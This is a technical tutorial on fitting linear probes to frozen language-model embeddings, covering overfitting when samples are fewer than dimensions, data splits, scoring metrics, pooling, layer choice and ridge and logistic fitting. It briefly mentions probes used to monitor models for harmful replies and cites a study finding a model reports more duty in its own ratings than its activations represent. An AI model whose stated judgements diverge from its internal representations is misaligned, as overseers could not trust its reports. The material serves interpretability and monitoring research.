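# Linear probes on frozen language-model embeddings: sample size, number of dimensions and bootstrap estimates of accuracy

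## What a linear probe on frozen embeddings measures

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier whose inputs are vectors computed inside a language model. Researchers run a set of texts through the model, store one of these vectors for each text, and fit the probe to predict a label from the vector, such as the writer's age or whether a film review is favourable. The language model's weights stay fixed, and fitting the probe takes little computing power. However, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and there are often fewer labelled texts than dimensions. A probe can then match its training labels perfectly and still predict the labels of new texts no better than chance.

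### From a text to one vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, a small neural network transforms the result, and the layer adds its output to the vector it received. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Its length, the hidden size, is normally the same for every token and layer. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers and a hidden size of 5,376. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) records 63 vectors per token from this model, one for the input and one for each layer, so a text of 200 tokens yields about 68 million numbers.

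A probe takes a much smaller input, usually one vector per text. A common way to get this vector is to average a layer's hidden states over all tokens. *FACET* (2026), which estimates personality traits from people's life stories, does this with the final layer of Mistral-7B and gets 4,096 numbers per transcript. Another way is to keep only the last token's hidden state. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last position can draw on the entire text, and *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses the final prompt token for this reason. Both methods produce a frozen embedding with d dimensions.

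A frozen language model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained, so the embedding of a given text never changes. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, often many millions of them. With a frozen model, a researcher computes each text's embedding once, stores it as a row in a table with n rows and d columns, and then uses ordinary regression.

### The probe and its two uses

For an embedding x, the probe computes a score

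s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where the weights w and the intercept b are the only numbers that training sets. A ridge probe uses s directly as its prediction of a numerical outcome, and training makes the squared errors small. A logistic probe turns s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and training makes the correct classes probable. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses both kinds on the same activations: squared error for a model's expected success rate on a question, logistic regression for whether it will succeed on a single attempt. Both kinds usually include a penalty on large weights. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the simpler of the two probes that Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained has 3,584 weights, one for each dimension of the hidden state.

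Some people build probes to use their predictions, and monitoring is currently the most active example. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to flag high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that ignore the user's instruction. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's Gemini Introspection team has worked on adding probes to Gemini models in production.

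Other researchers use probes to study what a model represents. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) trained one probe per motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differ only in why the person acted. They then applied the probes to Gemma 4 12B just before it rated a whistleblower's motives. On a scale where 1 is the level in texts that state the motive outright, the duty probe read 0.69 when the whistleblower reported internally, while the model's own rating was 1.18. Wu and Shi conclude that the model reports more duty than it represents.

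A probe used only for prediction can rely on any correlate of the label that also holds in future texts. But when the goal is to study representation, a probe that relies on a correlate in place of the label can't show that the model represents the label. A good score also doesn't prove that the model uses the information, so Wu and Shi also shifted the activations along the probed directions and checked whether the ratings changed.

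A poor probe score is weaker evidence than a good one, because a probe can miss information that the model has. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) fitted linear regressions from hidden states to the positions of stars and constellations. The regression for gpt-oss-120b did badly, yet when asked directly for coordinates, the model placed over 70% of the objects within one degree. The regression used only a few directions and one token position, and it did not recover this knowledge from them.

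A probe score depends on the embedding, the probe and the sample. Berdnikov and Liokumovich got much weaker fits from the same models and the same stars when the prompts no longer concerned closeness in the night sky. Changing the sample can matter just as much. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency averaged a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.587 when test conditions matched the training data and 0.379 on corpora from elsewhere. This kappa measures agreement on ordered grades, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The paper attributes the drop to probes relying partly on the language and topic of the texts.

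### Why a perfect fit is no evidence when n is below d

In d dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any two-class labelling of up to d + 1 points, as long as the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on. In the plane, where d = 2 and a hyperplane is a line, three points that are not on one line have eight possible labellings, and a line can separate the classes in each. Lines cannot separate every labelling of four points, such as the corners of a square when opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners have different labels.

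To prove this, we can code the two classes as +1 and −1 and look for weights and an intercept that make each training point's score exactly equal to its code. This gives n linear equations, one per point, in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the equations are independent, so a solution exists whatever the codes are. The same argument works for any list of n numbers, so a linear regression without a penalty can also fit every numerical outcome in its training set exactly.

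With 100 texts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe is guaranteed to fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The exception is when duplicate texts have conflicting labels, because a hyperplane cannot separate identical points.

A hyperplane can separate any labelling of d + 1 points in general position, and it can often separate many more points when the labels are random. If each label is set by a fair coin flip, the probability that some hyperplane separates the points is exactly one half at n = 2(d + 1). When d is large, the probability stays close to 1 until n comes near that number. In 4,096 dimensions that number is 8,194, so 7,000 randomly labelled points would almost certainly be separable.

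In a very small sample, a single coordinate of an embedding can separate two classes by chance. Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, calculated how many coordinates of a 4,096-dimensional embedding should do this. If each class has m examples and a coordinate is unrelated to the label, the probability that all of one class lies above all of the other is 2(m!)²/(2m)!. Multiplying by 4,096 gives an expected number of such coordinates above 1 for every m up to 7. With seven examples per class, one should expect about two coordinates that separate the sample perfectly but are useless for predicting the label of new examples.

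Fitting accidents of this kind is called overfitting. *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that its own probes may overfit. Its original probe had 5,376 dimensions but only 2,625 training examples, which is still more than many researchers have. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual situation in probing: the number of dimensions is comparable to or greater than the number of labels, and the training data are often nearly separable. A probe that fits its training data perfectly may do very well on new texts or no better than chance, and its training score is the same in both cases.

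### Training, validation and test data

The remedy is to score the probe on texts that were not used to fit it. Researchers fit the probe's weights on training data, use validation data to choose settings such as the layer or the penalty strength, and compute the reported score on test data. They keep a separate test set because the chosen setting scored best on the validation data partly by luck, so its validation score is slightly too high. Gao and colleagues divided each dataset into roughly 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test. When labels are scarce, many researchers instead use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five parts and score a probe on each part after fitting it on the other four.

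Examples that describe the same thing must stay on the same side of the train/test split. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had 4,700 prompts, made from 188 celestial objects in 25 phrasings each, so they held out all 25 prompts for an object together. If they had held out single prompts, the training data would have included the same object in 24 other phrasings, and a good score would have shown only that the regression could recognise the object.

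### Five ways to score a probe

Accuracy is the share of test texts that the probe classifies correctly. It is easy to interpret but misleading when one class is rare. If 90 of 100 test texts are negative, a probe that labels every text negative has an accuracy of 0.90.

Macro-F1 corrects for this by counting a rare class as much as a common one. It is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the texts the probe put in the class that belong there, and recall is the share of the texts belonging to the class that the probe found. The always-negative probe has an F1 of 0.95 on the negatives and 0 on the positives, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

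AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly picked positive text gets a higher score than a randomly picked negative one. It is calculated without choosing a cut-off. Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the balance of classes. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC as the probe's error because improvements are hard to see when AUROC is close to 1. A working monitor also needs a cut-off, which even a high AUROC does not provide.

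For numerical outcomes, the usual measure is Pearson's r, the covariance of predictions and true values divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Adding a constant to all the predictions or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change r, so a probe that predicts everyone's age ten years too high can still have an r of 1.

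Disattenuated r is a correlation corrected for measurement noise. A personality questionnaire gives somewhat different answers on different days, and that noise limits the correlation any predictor can reach. The correction divides r by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means measurement without error. Ganesan, Matero and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP*, used reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.77. The square root of their product is 0.73, so an observed r of 0.30 becomes 0.41. Their corrected figures are about 36% higher than the raw correlations, so they are not directly comparable with an uncorrected r from another paper.

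### Two older designs

Ganesan and colleagues studied how to use transformer embeddings to make predictions about people when a study has a few hundred participants and each embedding has 768 dimensions. They used seven tasks from three datasets: Facebook posts by adults and teenagers, essays by British eleven-year-olds, and posts by Reddit users in a forum on suicide.

| Outcome | Texts | Pool of labelled people | Test set | Score |
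|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Facebook posts | 10,000 | 5,000 | Pearson r |
| Gender | Facebook posts | 10,000 | 5,000 | macro-F1 |
| Extraversion | Facebook posts | 10,000 | 5,000 | disattenuated r |
| Openness | Facebook posts | 10,000 | 5,000 | disattenuated r |
| Gender | School essays | 9,217 | 1,000 | macro-F1 |
| Social adjustment in childhood | School essays | 9,217 | 1,000 | disattenuated r |
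| Suicide risk, four levels | Reddit posts | 496 | 125 | macro-F1 |

The main models were the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2, each with about 110 million parameters. The team averaged the token vectors in each message into a message vector, then averaged each person's message vectors into a single embedding. They drew training sets of different sizes from the pools, starting at 50 people, and fitted ridge and logistic probes to the full embeddings and to shortened ones. The design is weakest for the suicide-risk task, where the 125 test subjects are spread over four risk levels, leaving few people in each.

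Buckmann and Hill, both at the Bank of England, tested linear probes on 17 sentence-classification tasks, ten with two classes, six with three and one with four. The tasks included classifying the policy stance of central bankers' statements, the sentiment of financial news, irony and hate speech in tweets, clickbait headlines and spam comments. Their standard model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They placed a short instruction around each sentence before computing its 4,096-dimensional embedding. They set aside 20% of each dataset for testing, trained penalised logistic probes on samples from the rest, and repeated the procedure 50 times. Their table of results covers training sizes from 10 to 400, all less than a tenth of the number of dimensions. They did the work in late 2023 and compared the probes with GPT-4, which answered the same questions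 without examples.

### Model sizes in 2026

The models used in both designs are now dated. Small models are still studied, though. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) covers 29 models from Pythia-70M upwards, and left out several with 32 billion parameters or more because they did not fit in memory. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) covers a more typical academic range, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models of between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Wu and Wei used models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich used models with 32 to 235 billion. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) includes probes in experiments on models with 30 to 320 billion.

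Hidden sizes have grown far less than parameter counts. The table below combines figures from *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the depression study, *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* and *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The last column is d + 1.

| Model | Parameters | Hidden size d | Points a hyperplane can always separate |
|---|---|---|---|
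| GPT-2 | 124 million | 768 | 769 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1,024 | 1,025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 2,048 | 2,049 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 3,584 | 3,585 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | 4,097 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 5,376 | 5,377 |
| Kimi-Linear | 48 billion | 2,304 | 2,305 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 4,096 | 4,097 |

GLM-5.3-Flash carries four parallel streams of 4,096 numbers each, so a probe on all of them would have 16,384 dimensions. A probe on one stream would have 4,096, the same as for Llama 3.1 8B, although GLM-5.3-Flash has forty times as many parameters. Moving from a 2019 model with 768 dimensions to one with 4,096 is about a fivefold increase. A sample of 500 labelled texts is already too small to rule out a perfect fit by chance at 768 dimensions, and it is smaller still relative to 4,096.

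## Turning texts into a table of embeddings

A researcher building the table of embeddings for a probe has to choose a language model, a layer, a way to reduce each text's token vectors to one, and whether to add words around the text. Most of these choices move the score by a few points, though a bad one can lower it by far more. They can also let test data influence the probe before it is fitted.

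### Which language model

Ganesan and colleagues compared four models. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word from the words before it, and XLNet was trained to predict words one at a time in shuffled orders. The table gives the scores for the full 768-dimensional embeddings, with n = 100 before the slash and n = 500 after it.

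| Outcome | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (r) | 0.615 / 0.721 | 0.649 / 0.737 | 0.625 / 0.715 | 0.579 / 0.693 |
| Gender, Facebook (macro-F1) | 0.754 / 0.831 | 0.753 / 0.830 | 0.698 / 0.810 | 0.708 / 0.794 |
| Gender, essays (macro-F1) | 0.758 / 0.849 | 0.788 / 0.859 | 0.755 / 0.828 | 0.681 / 0.790 |
| Extraversion (disattenuated r) | 0.176 / 0.332 | 0.167 / 0.331 | 0.144 / 0.314 | 0.090 / 0.242 |
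| Openness (disattenuated r) | 0.225 / 0.395 | 0.213 / 0.382 | 0.152 / 0.364 | 0.110 / 0.307 |
| Social adjustment (disattenuated r) | 0.457 / 0.507 | 0.443 / 0.519 | 0.457 / 0.506 | 0.361 / 0.508 |
| Suicide risk (macro-F1) | 0.400 / 0.489 | 0.381 / 0.447 | 0.357 / 0.424 | 0.335 / 0.371 |

GPT-2 came last on six of the seven outcomes at both sample sizes. Ganesan and colleagues recommend RoBERTa, mainly because of a second comparison in which they first compressed the embeddings to 128 dimensions. With the full embeddings, BERT did at least as well. The number of labelled people mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-2 with 500 people beat the best model with 100 on every outcome except suicide risk.

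Among newer models, size helps a little. In the *RAPTOR* experiments, Gao and colleagues averaged probe accuracy over six two-class tasks, choosing the layer on validation data. Mean accuracy rose from 85.0% with Qwen 2.5 3B to 86.9% with Qwen 2.5 32B, and from 87.7% with Llama 3.1 8B to 89.3% with Llama 3.1 70B. Buckmann and Hill found no gain from a larger model. With 100 training examples, mean accuracy was 0.80 for Llama 2 7B and 0.79 for both Llama 2 13B and the 3-billion-parameter Zephyr. Storing the weights in 2 bits instead of 8 changed the probes' accuracy less than it changed the accuracy of the model's own answers.

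Two models built to produce text embeddings did worse in the same test, scoring 0.75 and 0.73. However, Buckmann and Hill had put a question around each text, which helped the generative models but not the embedding models. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* did not add a question and found that Gemma 3 12B, with embeddings taken from a good layer, only matched a specialised embedding model derived from the Gemma 3 family.

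### Frozen embeddings against fine-tuning

Ganesan and colleagues also compared probes on frozen embeddings with fine-tuning the top two of RoBERTa's twelve layers, which adjusts tens of millions of weights. Both methods used at most 20 messages per person.

| n | Method | Age (r) | Gender (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fine-tuned | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 100 | Frozen | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 500 | Fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.60 |
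| 500 | Frozen | 0.66 | 0.74 |

An extensive search over learning rates and other training settings did not close the gap. The two methods differed in how they used the messages as well as in whether they updated the model's weights, and this may explain some of the large gap for gender. For fine-tuning, the team gave every message its writer's label and then combined the message predictions, taking the mean for age and the most common answer for gender. The probe used one averaged vector per person. The test also covers only one model, two outcomes and five random samples per setting, and it left out adapter methods, which train far fewer weights.

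### Which layer

Training shapes a generative model's final layer for predicting the next token, which may remove information that a probe could use. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 embedding tasks, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Part of this advantage comes from selection, because the best of dozens of intermediate layers will usually beat any one layer picked in advance.

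*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* avoids most of this problem by also scoring a fixed depth. Across nine models and 24 classification tasks, replacing the final layer's output with the output at 60% depth changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. Each layer also rescales its running vector before passing it to the layer's small neural network, and probes on this rescaled vector at the same depth gained 2.0 to 3.5 points over the final-layer output. The researchers picked both the depth and the vector after seeing results on these same tasks, so the gain on new tasks is probably somewhat smaller.

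The best depth varies by model. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, tested three layers in each of three models and chose the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a layer two-thirds of the way up Gemma 2 9B and the middle layer of Mistral 7B. Picking a layer without testing it can lower accuracy. For Qwen 2.5 3B in *RAPTOR*, accuracy averaged 78.3% over all layers, against 85.0% at the layer chosen on validation data. Ganesan and colleagues used the second-to-last layer throughout, which is reasonable for BERT-like models, but they did not test it against other layers.

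### Last token or average

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that training a model to predict the next token does not require its last hidden state to summarize the text. The obvious alternative is to average the hidden states over all tokens, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Agarwal compared 19 ways of combining token vectors on 17 concepts, such as toxicity and academic tone, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. A two-level average over windows of tokens had the highest mean AUROC, 0.780, compared with 0.770 for the plain average and 0.764 for the last token. These differences are small because many of the concepts were either easy for every method or too hard for any of them. On the six concepts of medium difficulty, the two-level average beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The ranking also depended on the model, with the last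 token doing better than the plain average in Llama but worse in Gemma and Mistral.

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, found the opposite when distinguishing rhetorical questions from real ones in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Logistic probes on averaged embeddings did no better than probes on the last token's embedding, and their scores varied more across layers. The texts were short, at about 39 tokens on Twitter and 59 on Reddit.

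Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, fitted ridge probes to predict people's mood, empathy and distress. With GPT-2, averaging tokens gave a mean r of 0.54 for single texts, against 0.52 for the last token. The gap was much wider for predictions per person, 0.53 against 0.32, though there were only 120 people for two of the outcomes and 180 for the other two. They averaged tokens from the second-to-last layer but took the last token from the final layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling. With BERT and RoBERTa, averaging gave similar results to using the special token that these models place at the start of a text.

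A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used this kind of probe, called an attention probe, to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its reasoning. The attention probe reached 88% accuracy, while a linear probe on single positions reached 32%. An attention probe has more weights to fit and is not a linear probe on a fixed embedding. But when the relevant information is in a few tokens of a long text, a fixed pooling rule can miss most of it.

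### Several texts by one person

Ganesan and colleagues averaged token embeddings within each message, then averaged the message embeddings for each person, which gives each of a person's messages equal weight. If someone wrote one message of 5 tokens and another of 95, each contributes half of the person's embedding, whereas a single average over all 100 tokens would give the short message a weight of 5%. The two-step average suits outcomes that show up across many occasions, but it lets many one-word replies outweigh a few long posts.

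Averaging also shrinks the differences between rows of the table. Take a single coordinate of the embedding. Suppose people's long-run averages have variance τ², and one person's messages vary around that person's average with variance σ². If the messages are independent, the average of m messages has variance

τ² + σ²/m

across people. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 20, single messages have a variance of 21, and only about 5% of it reflects stable differences between people. Averages of 20 messages have a variance of 2, and half of it does. The spread has fallen by a factor of ten, yet the remaining differences are far more useful to a probe. People with few messages keep noisier embeddings than people with many.

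The mean vector that everyone shares does not shrink, and Ganesan and colleagues note that it comes to dominate person embeddings, which then all point in nearly the same direction. A linear probe can offset this common mean with its intercept. The small differences between people cause more trouble, because the probe needs larger weights to turn them into the same predictions, and the penalty discourages large weights.

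Averaging can also remove real information when a text covers many subjects. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derived the loss for sentence vectors of length 1. They measured distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If m sentence vectors have a mean pairwise distance C, their mean distance from the averaged vector is

1 − √(1 − C(m − 1)/m).

For ten sentences, this is 0.09 when C is 0.2 and 0.26 when C is 0.5, so the average is closer to the sentences of a focused text than to those of a varied one. A small spread does no harm by itself, since three embedding models with typical distances between sentences of about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 perform about equally well in practice. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) likewise found that modern text encoders lose little by averaging, because the token vectors within each text lie close together.

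### A question around the text

Buckmann and Hill placed each text in a prompt that included a question about its label. For a tweet, the prompt contained an introduction, the tweet, and a question such as whether the tweet was ironic, with instructions to answer yes or no. They took the embedding at the point where the answer would begin. This raised accuracy in most of their 17 datasets. They also compared eight wordings on two datasets. Removing most or all of the instructions lowered accuracy at small n by 0.1 to 0.2. Rewording complete instructions changed accuracy by only about 0.05.

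The question makes the model compute something close to the label before the probe receives the embedding. It also makes the embeddings vary along fewer directions, which helps when n is small. In the median dataset, the direction with the most variation accounted for 23% of the variance with the question and 10% without it. The probe was still much more accurate than the model's own answers, with a mean accuracy of 0.80 after training on 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for Llama 2's direct answers.

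When the prompt asks a question about the text, the last token's embedding seems to work better than the average over all tokens. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, asked Llama 3.2 1B which emotion a Reddit comment expressed, then checked how well clusters of embeddings matched 28 emotion labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the last token scored 0.171 and the average over the whole prompt scored 0.042. Without the question, the score was 0.106. This tested clustering in one small model, so these choices may affect probe accuracy less.

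### Keeping test data out of the table

Researchers have to split the data into training, validation and test sets before any step that learns from the data, and they have to keep all texts by one person, or from one source, in the same set. Soni and colleagues used ten folds with no user on both sides of a split, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) grouped its folds by source passage. Exact copies of a text also have to stay in the same set. Agarwal found and removed 87 passages that were in both the training and test sets. Resampling with replacement creates copies too, so researchers must set the test data aside before resampling.

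Related texts with opposite labels can lower a score instead of raising it. In Agarwal's study, the negative examples were the positive passages with the words that indicated the concept removed or replaced. If one version of a passage is in the training folds and the other is in the test fold, the probe will tend to mislabel the test version because the two are nearly identical. Four of the hardest concepts had mean AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.41, clearly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Agarwal concludes that the models don't represent these concepts well, but the split between near-identical passages would explain scores below chance better than missing information does.

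Many researchers standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They should compute both numbers on the training data and apply them unchanged to the validation and test data, as Gao and colleagues did in *RAPTOR*. If they used all rows, the test texts would affect the probe's training inputs. For the same reason, they should fit PCA only on the training data or on separate unlabelled texts.

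The layer is one of the settings to choose on validation data. With dozens of candidates, the best score can be well above that layer's true accuracy by chance. For a true accuracy of 0.80 measured on 200 texts, the standard error is about 0.028. If 30 layers all had this true accuracy and their errors were independent, the expected best score would be about 0.86. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

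The emotion study by Iyer and colleagues lacked this separation. They trained probes on seven models and reported macro-F1 scores of 0.360 to 0.404 for the 28 labels. For each model, they used the layer whose clusters best matched the labels across all 36,308 comments, so the labels of the probe's held-out comments had helped to choose the layer. In a nested design, they would have chosen the layer within each training set and scored the probe on comments that had played no part in the choice. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge this and call their probe results descriptive. The bias is probably modest, since they chose layers by clustering and not by probe score. The results support the claim that emotion labels can be recovered from these layers in this dataset, but they don't give an unbiased estimate of how well the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, would do on new comments.

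## Fitting ridge and logistic probes

When there are fewer labelled texts than dimensions, infinitely many linear probes fit the training labels exactly, and the penalty on large weights determines which one the software returns. The strength of this penalty, λ, is therefore the most important setting of a linear probe. Software packages define λ differently, which has made some compatible published results look contradictory.

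### The ridge solution

Let X be the table of embeddings, with n rows and d columns, and let y be the list of n outcomes. Subtracting the training mean from each column of X and from y takes the intercept out of the problem. A ridge probe then minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖·‖² stands for a sum of squares. Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. When n is below d, the rank of XᵀX is at most n, so this d-by-d matrix has no inverse. Adding λ to its diagonal raises every eigenvalue by λ, which makes the inverse exist and the solution unique.

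There is a cheaper way to compute the same weights. The zero-gradient condition is equivalent to λw = Xᵀ(y − Xw), so the weight vector is a weighted sum of the training embeddings, w = Xᵀa. Substituting this into the condition gives

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The matrix to invert is now n × n. With 100 texts and 4,096 dimensions, it has 10,000 entries instead of 16.8 million. This form also shows that the probe gives no weight to any direction perpendicular to all the training embeddings.

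The singular value decomposition, X = USVᵀ, shows what the penalty does. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the embedding space. The singular value s_j measures how far the training texts spread along direction v_j, and s_j² is n times their variance along it. The column u_j of U holds the texts' positions along v_j, rescaled to length 1. The ridge probe's predictions for its training texts are

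Xw = Σ_j [s_j²/(s_j² + λ)] (u_jᵀy) u_j.

Ridge multiplies each direction's contribution by a factor of s_j²/(s_j² + λ), which is close to 1 for directions along which the texts vary a lot and close to 0 for those along which they hardly vary. An unpenalised fit uses a factor of 1 for every direction. PCA uses the same directions, with a factor of 1 for those it keeps and 0 for the rest.

### Effective degrees of freedom

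The sum of these shrinkage factors,

df(λ) = Σ_j s_j²/(s_j² + λ),

is the effective degrees of freedom of the probe. It falls from the rank of X at λ = 0 towards zero as λ grows. The table works through an example with four directions.

| s² | Factor at λ = 0.1 | Factor at λ = 1 | Factor at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
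| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Sum, df(λ) | 3.40 | 2.49 | 1.51 |

With λ = 1, the probe has four weights but about as much freedom to fit the data as an unpenalised regression on 2.5 inputs. A strong enough penalty can make df as small as needed for the sample size, however many weights the probe has, so a probe with 4,096 weights can learn something useful from 100 texts.

Ridge shrinkage works best when directions with large variance are more likely to matter for the label. If the label depends on a direction along which the texts hardly vary, ridge will suppress that direction along with the noise.

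### The error peak near n = d

Without a penalty, adding training data can make a linear regression worse. Along direction v_j, the unpenalised weight is u_jᵀy/s_j. Noise with variance σ² in the outcomes adds noise with variance σ²/s_j² to this weight, which is very large when s_j is close to zero.

X typically has singular values close to zero when n is near d. If the entries of X are independent and standard normal, the nonzero singular values lie roughly between |√d − √n| and √d + √n. With d = 4,096 and n = 400, they run from about 44 to 84. With n = 4,096, they run from almost 0 to 128. A set of 4,096 training texts therefore barely differs along some directions, and an unpenalised probe uses those tiny differences to fit the noise in the labels.

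For inputs of this kind, noise adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the expected test error when n > d + 1. When n < d − 1, many probes fit the training data perfectly. For the one with the smallest weights, which ridge approaches as λ goes to zero, noise adds σ²n/(d − n − 1). This probe also misses a share 1 − n/d of the signal, because the training texts don't span the whole space. The table uses d = 100 and σ² = 1.

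| n | Extra error from noise | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 50 | 1.02 | 50% |
| 90 | 10.0 | 10% |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0% |

*Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) gives a proof for the limit in which n and d grow together, with separate cases for d below and above n. The pattern became widely known as "double descent" in 2019, when researchers plotted error against the number of parameters in neural networks, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades earlier and reproduces it with a linear model.

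A penalty removes the peak by limiting the weights. The ridge weight along v_j is u_jᵀy multiplied by s_j/(s_j² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ), however small s_j is. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak is not expected in regularised models and suggests this as a reason studies of large language models generally don't show it.

The peak can also disappear when most of the variance lies in a few directions. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) found no peak for a recurrent network whose features had rapidly shrinking variances, because most of those variances were zero to within the computer's rounding error. In embeddings, the smallest variances are still above zero, so an unpenalised probe can use those directions. Someone who fits unpenalised regressions to 4,096-dimensional embeddings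 could therefore see the score fall as the sample grows from 2,000 to 4,000 texts and wrongly conclude that the new labels are bad.

### Choosing λ for a ridge probe

Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the probe n times, each time leaving out one text and predicting it. For ridge regression with a fixed λ, a single fit is enough. If e_i is text i's error in the full fit, its error when left out is exactly

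e_i/(1 − h_i),

where h_i is the i-th diagonal entry of X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, plus 1/n for the intercept. The number h_i measures how strongly text i's own outcome pulls its prediction. A text with a training error of 0.1 and an h_i of 0.9 would have an error of 1.0 if it had been left out.

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each h_i by the average, which is df/n if df now includes 1 for the intercept:

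GCV(λ) = (mean squared training error)/(1 − df/n)².

Suppose n is 100 and the outcomes have variance 1. A weak penalty gives a training error of 0.20 with 60 degrees of freedom, and a stronger penalty gives 0.50 with 20. GCV estimates their test errors as 0.20/0.16 = 1.25 and 0.50/0.64 = 0.78. The first probe fits the training data better, but on new texts it should do worse than always predicting the mean, which gives an error of about 1.

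Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested GCV on ridge regressions built from image-recognition networks. The inputs were the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its weights, so there were far more dimensions than images. Across five pairs of network and dataset, with varying n and λ, the correlation between GCV and the actual test error ranged from 0.979 to 0.999. Over 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the actual test error in both absolute and relative terms. An estimate based on the size of the weights had correlations between −0.48 and −0.79, so it ranked the fits in roughly the wrong order.

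These were image networks, and the inputs were not hidden states. But Wei and colleagues' proof for GCV relies on a general property of large random matrices, so there is good reason to expect similar results for text embeddings. They found the largest discrepancies at very small penalties, where the training error and 1 − df/n both approach zero.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted ridge probes to activations from Llama 2 7B and Pythia 2.8B to predict where places are and when historical figures lived. He chose λ from 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000 using RidgeCV, a function in the Python library scikit-learn that uses the leave-one-out shortcut. Testing a wide range of values takes little extra computation, because one decomposition of X works for every λ.

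Both shortcuts leave out one row at a time, so they cannot keep related rows together. They tend to choose too small a λ when a person contributed several rows or when the training set is a bootstrap resample. Ordinary cross-validation with all related rows in the same fold is safer in these cases.

### The logistic probe and separable classes

Code the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1, and let s_i = w·x_i + b be the probe's score for text i. Gao and colleagues' *RAPTOR* is a logistic probe that minimises

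(1/n) Σ_i log(1 + e^(−y_i s_i)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

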